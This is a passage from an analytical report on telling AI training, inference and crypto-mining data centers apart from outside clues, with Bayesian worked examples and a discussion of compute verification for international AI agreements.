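The shares measure spending, so they understate the final runs' share of the computation actually done. Experiments leave chips idle more often because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

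Inference for users takes a larger share than final training runs, but usually less than R&D as a whole. Epoch AI relies on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. OpenAI also reportedly recorded $1 billion for research computing, whose cost it spread over several years. The $5 billion total for R&D would fit these figures if that computing cost $2 billion up front and OpenAI spread it over two years.

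| Company and period | All R&D, including final runs | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Less than a third |

Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 figures from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40 percent, which imply that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, compared with reported training costs of $4.1 billion. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, which lists a computing bill of $8.9 billion for the half-year (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The share spent on customers seems to have fallen, but part of the change may come from the different methods, because the gross margin used for 2025 can include costs other than computing.

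Huang and colleagues cite an estimate that inference can account for up to 90 percent of a model's lifetime energy use. That figure differs from these estimates because it compares a single model's training with its use, and leaves out experiments and unreleased models. On the same basis, inference made up 79 percent of OpenAI's 2024 spending, with about $0.5 billion going to final training runs and $1.8 billion to inference. Its share falls to 26 percent when all R&D is included.

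Labeling a typical OpenAI server "training" in 2024 would have been right about 74 percent of the time if training meant all R&D, but only about 7 percent of the time if it meant a final run. Neither figure applies to a particular building, because a company can handle all its customer requests in one place and run all its experiments in another. The estimates also cover only part of the industry. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers together used computing equivalent to about 6.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, and puts the world total at around 20 million.

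### What a site could train

A site's capacity for training changes much more slowly than its use. Training mainly requires enough accelerators, a fast network and power, all of which last for years.

Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply there notes that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more. The US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used the same number as its reporting threshold.

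The table below shows how long sites of different sizes would take to perform 10²⁶ operations. It assumes that each site uses H100 chips at 25 percent utilization, that each chip draws 1.05 kW including its share of the server's power, and that a network connects all the chips.

| IT load | H100s | Days for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW, a small city site | 4,800 | 980 |
| 55 MW | 52,000 | 90 |
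| 340 MW, the size of Colossus 1 | 324,000 | 15 |
| 824 MW, the size of Abilene | 785,000 | 6 |

At 15 percent utilization, each of these times would be two-thirds longer. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the actual time at Abilene would be shorter. Reinforcement learning would lengthen it, because the chips work less efficiently while they generate answers.

A small city site would need nearly three years to train a leading model, so the conclusion that it can't do so on its own will hold until someone replaces its chips or enlarges its power supply. Colossus 1 had the capacity to train such a model before Anthropic moved in, and it keeps that capacity while it serves customers.

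That claim stays true over time but is not very informative, because it is true of so many sites. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million to $340 million, or 2 to 4 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.19 million H100s, could have finished that run in four days. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100s could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

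The gap between what companies could train and what they do train may not last. Epoch AI wrote after the release of GPT-5 that growth in the computing power used for training runs had slowed while construction continued, which left room for much larger runs. Ko and Zhu cite forecasts that a single leading run could draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Very few sites could hold even a large part of such a run, so checking whether a site could train at this scale would then considerably shorten the list of possible training sites.

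### What "is training now" has to include

A claim about a site's current use should state the period it covers and the share of the site's capacity involved. Anthropic has published similar figures for its own computing. It estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, and that R&D carried out by AI took about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. These shares describe one week, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check them.

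Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic version. Each company would log the type and GPU-hours of every job and publish the totals. Types would include R&D, inference for customers, inference for its own staff, and monitoring. In their hypothetical example of an agreed slowdown, R&D on new capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. This change would need no new buildings or chips, so satellite images taken before and after the agreement could look the same.

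A label based on a site's main use can also hide a large training run. Suppose that for three months a 340 MW site uses 80 percent of its capacity to serve customers and the rest for training. "Inference site" would accurately describe most of its work, but the 68 MW used for training could still complete 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days, on the same assumptions as in the table.

Company logs would need to be very accurate to rule this out. Dean and Larsen consider a basic log too easy to cheat, and estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to evade them. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing, the error for Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would be equivalent to about 71,000 H100s, enough to train a model using 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months.

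## How reliable is a judgment that combines several clues?

Until companies publish logs that inspectors can check, outsiders have to infer a site's use from incomplete clues. Combining several clues can give a much better answer than any one alone, but an analyst who counts the same fact twice or forgets how rare the suspected use is can become confident in a wrong answer.

### How much one clue is worth

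The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a clue. It is the probability of seeing the clue if the facility has one use, divided by the probability of seeing it if the facility has another. A ratio of 10 favors the first use, a ratio of 0.1 favors the second equally strongly, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

How strongly a clue points to a data center depends on what else the building could be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43 percent of commercial buildings over about 200,000 square feet had a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. If we assume that 90 percent of 10 MW data centers have cooling towers, a 10 MW data center is 30 times as likely to have one as a smaller commercial building, but only about twice as likely as a larger one.

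To combine clues, an analyst starts with the prior odds, which are the odds before looking at any clue, and multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for clue 1 × ratio for clue 2 × …

A probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The rule holds only if the clues are independent within each use, meaning that seeing one clue doesn't make another more likely.

The starting probability for each use should reflect how common that use is among similar sites. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* describes an inventory of 9,946 existing and planned data centers and treats 391 of them, or 4 percent, as AI sites. By 2030, those 391 sites would have 29 percent of the capacity, averaging about 124 MW each, compared with about 12 MW for the rest. Four percent would therefore be far too low a starting probability of AI use for a 200 MW data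 center.

### A 200 MW site that opened as a mine

Suppose a 200 MW site opened as a bitcoin mine and its owner has since talked about AI. Assume, for illustration, that one in five such sites has converted to AI and the rest are still mining, so the prior odds that this site has converted are 1 to 4.

| Clue | Probability if AI | Probability if mining | Likelihood ratio | Odds of AI afterwards | Who can see it |
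|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New row of backup generators | 70% | 5% | 14 | 3.5 to 1 (78%) | Public |
| Old fan walls still in place | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 1.75 to 1 (64%) | Public |
| Full load for three hours with power at $150 per MWh | 90% | 15% | 6 | 10.5 to 1 (91%) | Grid operator |

The public could reach only 64 percent confidence, while the grid operator could reach 91 percent. Both figures depend on guesses. If 15 percent of working mines had generators, instead of 5 percent, the grid operator's confidence would fall to 78 percent.

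The example also leaves out sites that both mine and run AI. Suppose that out of 100 sites, 80 only mine, 10 only run AI and 10 are mixed. Assume that a mixed site has new generators 70 percent of the time and old fan walls 95 percent of the time, and that it stays at full load through the expensive hours 10 percent of the time. After the two public clues, a mixed site is the most likely answer at 53 percent, followed by mining alone at 25 percent and AI alone at 22 percent. Seeing the site stay at full load through the expensive hours then raises the probability of AI alone to 69 percent, well below the 91 percent in the simpler version.

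An analyst should also avoid giving any clue a probability of zero under a particular use. Miners seldom have a reason to buy chillers, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that SatVu's description of its thermal image of the Rockdale mine mentions "rooftop chillers". SatVu may have used the term loosely. But an analyst who had put the probability of chillers at a mine at zero would have ruled out mining at Rockdale, and no later evidence could have changed that conclusion.

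### Clues with a common cause

Dense racks, liquid cooling and large chillers can look like three separate signs of AI, although all three may follow from one purchase of accelerators. Suppose the owner of the old mine has removed the mining machines, and the question is now whether the new tenant runs AI or something else, such as simulations or film rendering. Again, the numbers are illustrative:

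- 80 percent of AI tenants install dense accelerator racks, and the rest use older, air-cooled servers.
- 10 percent of other tenants install dense accelerator racks.
- Each of the three clues appears at 95 percent of sites with such racks and at 2 percent of sites without them.

Each clue alone has a likelihood ratio of about 6.8. Multiplying the three gives 309, which would turn even odds into 99.7 percent confidence in AI. The correct ratio for all three together is 8, which gives 89 percent. The first clue gives a ratio of 6.8, the second raises it by a factor of only 1.18, and the third adds almost nothing.

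Signs of accelerators can't multiply the odds that a tenant does AI work by more than 8, however many the analyst collects, because AI tenants are only eight times as likely as others to install accelerators. Raising the odds further takes evidence about the work itself, such as a filing that names the tenant's business.

The three clues reinforce one another on the simpler question of whether the site has dense accelerator racks. Each clue has a ratio of 47.5 for that question, and using all three reduces the effect of misreading any one of them, as long as the mistakes are unrelated.

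Documents can also share a source. If a news report, a directory entry and a database all rely on one press release, they count as one clue.

### When the suspected use is rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 monitored sites train large models. A test catches 96 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, the rates that Kimpson and colleagues obtained in simulations. On average, it would flag 19.2 training sites (20 × 0.96) and 9.8 others (980 × 0.01), so about 66 percent of the flagged sites would be training large models.

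If only 2 of the 1,000 sites were training AI, 16 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 96 percent if 200 were.

An operator who disguises training makes the test even less reliable. The strongest disguise Kimpson and colleagues found varies the amount of work in each step, which blurs the rhythm. In small-scale tests, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93 to 267 percent more computing. The table applies their detection rates to the same 1,000 sites.

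| Test | Training sites flagged | Other sites flagged | Training sites missed | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One five-minute record, no disguise | 19.2 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 66% |
| One five-minute record, strongest disguise | 5.4 | 9.8 | 14.6 | 36% |
| A full day, strongest disguise | 17.4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 95% |

The table also shows that the absence of an alarm may be weak evidence against training. If no training operator uses a disguise, a site that raises no alarm in one record has less than a 0.1 percent chance of being a training site, down from 2 percent. If every training operator uses the strongest disguise, the chance falls only to 1.5 percent.

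These figures assume that the other 980 sites produce false alarms at the simulated rate for ordinary inference. If 50 of them ran work other than training that had a training-like rhythm, and the test flagged 97 percent of those, it would produce about 58 false flags, and only a quarter of all flags would be correct.

A test with many false flags can still save inspectors effort. They would visit 29 sites instead of 1,000 and, if the training sites were not disguised, would miss fewer than one of them on average.

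### Which clues separate which uses

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence for each clue, not measured likelihood ratios.

| Clue | Mine or AI | Ordinary cloud or AI | Training or inference | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators and chillers | Strong if present, weak if absent | None | None | Public |
| Power per floor area | Weak | Strong at 600 W per square foot or more, weak below | None | Public roughly, grid operator better |
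| Location | Weak | Weak | Weak, except for very small city sites | Public |
| New direct fiber between AI campuses | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Public |
| Company filings | Strong | Moderate | None | Public |
| Shutdown price that follows the hashprice | Strong | None | None | Grid operator |
| Loss and recovery after a voltage dip | Moderate | None | Almost none | Grid operator |
| Power swing about once a second | Strong | Moderate | Strong in simulations, untested at real sites | Grid operator with a fast meter, or inspector |
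| Current probe on each GPU's cable | Strong | Strong | Strong in tests on single GPUs | Inspector |

The public can tell a mine from an AI site reasonably well, especially when the owner files reports. Nearly every public clue for telling training from inference is weak or useless. Their likelihood ratios are close to 1, so multiplying several together still gives a number close to 1.

### Has anyone tested such judgments on whole sites?

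No published study appears to have tested how accurately outsiders can sort sites with known uses into mining, cloud computing, training and inference. Some studies have tested parts of the problem.

The closest example is the screening model in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. The team reviewed 2,280 public records on 451 candidate facilities and found site-specific evidence of AI at 181 of them. They tested the model's rules on companies it had not learned from. Companies often reuse a building design, so a model tested on familiar companies could score well by recognizing the company.

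They measured each rule by its enrichment, which is the share of its selected sites with documented AI divided by the share among all sites in the test. If 1.8 percent of all sites (181 of 9,946) had documented AI and a rule had an enrichment of 10, 18 percent of the sites it selected would have documented AI. The other 82 percent might be false alarms or AI sites whose owners had disclosed nothing. Enrichment therefore can't give a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. They also caution that the weights they assign to uncertain sites are not calibrated probabilities.

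A narrower test covered only whether satellite images can reveal data centers of any kind. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier Joshua Clymer published in 2025 found every known data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. They warn that the 10 MW threshold rests on this one analysis.

FAS compared images with company statements at a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. At Colossus in Memphis, FAS estimated that a new substation could supply about 150 MW because it was the same size as an existing one, and the local utility's announcement matched. Neither check covered what the computers do.

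### How filings could supply the missing test

With miners' filings as the source of known answers, a test could work as follows:

1. List sites whose owners report mining or AI use on a given date, and leave out the months of conversion.
2. Collect satellite images from those dates, and remove names and captions.
3. Ask analysts who don't know the answers to label each site as mining, AI, mixed or unclear.
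4. Count the errors of each kind, and record which clues appeared together.
5. Set the rules using some companies' sites, and test them on other companies' sites.

The fourth step would replace guesses with measured ratios. If analysts found generators at 27 of 30 AI sites and 3 of 60 mines, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Records of how often clues appear together would show how much a second clue adds to the evidence once the first is known.

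The test's precision would be limited even if it covered cloud campuses, purpose-built AI halls and warehouses as well as the converted mines. If analysts make no errors on *n* sites, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. The US government has identified 137 crypto mines, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Classifying all of them correctly would still leave room for an error rate of about 2 percent, and many belong to companies that don't file reports.

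Grid operators could run a similar test on load profiles, because they often know which customers are mines. For training and inference, AI companies would have to supply the labels from their own records.

### What proposals for AI agreements expect from outside observation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. It divides the task into four checks: that declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden.

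They propose six layers of verification, each of which could cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues list satellite images, public information and the classification of work from power readings as supplements, not among the six, because each is either too limited to complete any of the checks or can clearly be evaded. Outside observation could still make cheating harder. A state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience in such projects, and that company's staff could report it.

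Cryptocurrency mining is easier to check than most computing work because its output can prove that the calculation took place. An inspector can run a submitted guess through the hash function once and see whether the result meets the target. This proves that someone did the mining, but not that they did it at the site in question.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", and independence matters for layers as it does for clues. If two layers each catch 80 percent of violations and their failures are unrelated, only 4 percent of violations escape both. But whistleblower programs and interviews could both fail if a government gives the work to a small, loyal team, and then close to 20 percent might escape. An operator can also choose the easiest way to cheat, so a system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

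Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. A state could split 100,000 Nvidia H100s among 20 sites and train one model across them. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 US homes, which is too little to stand out. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from production to the data center. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centers might work if an agreement covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips.

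Koopmanschap and Barten similarly consider hidden sites mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW, if nobody tries to disguise them. At 1 MW, a data center may have the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. Steady power use doesn't single out a data center either, because mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. If a state actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

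Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, call for access inside the site once inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart consider counting chips and installing cameras feasible within a year if governments agree. To tell training from inference, they suggest that an inspector review the code once while recording the chips' power draw, then leave and watch for power draw that differs from the recording. Baker and colleagues say that precise checks of chip use may need a sensor on every AI chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but leave a larger margin of error.

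They also suggest how to respond to ambiguous evidence, such as a lone alarm from a power meter. An inspector could ask for an explanation, then open a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive monitoring of the site. They would consider a temporary shutdown or partial penalties only after these steps.
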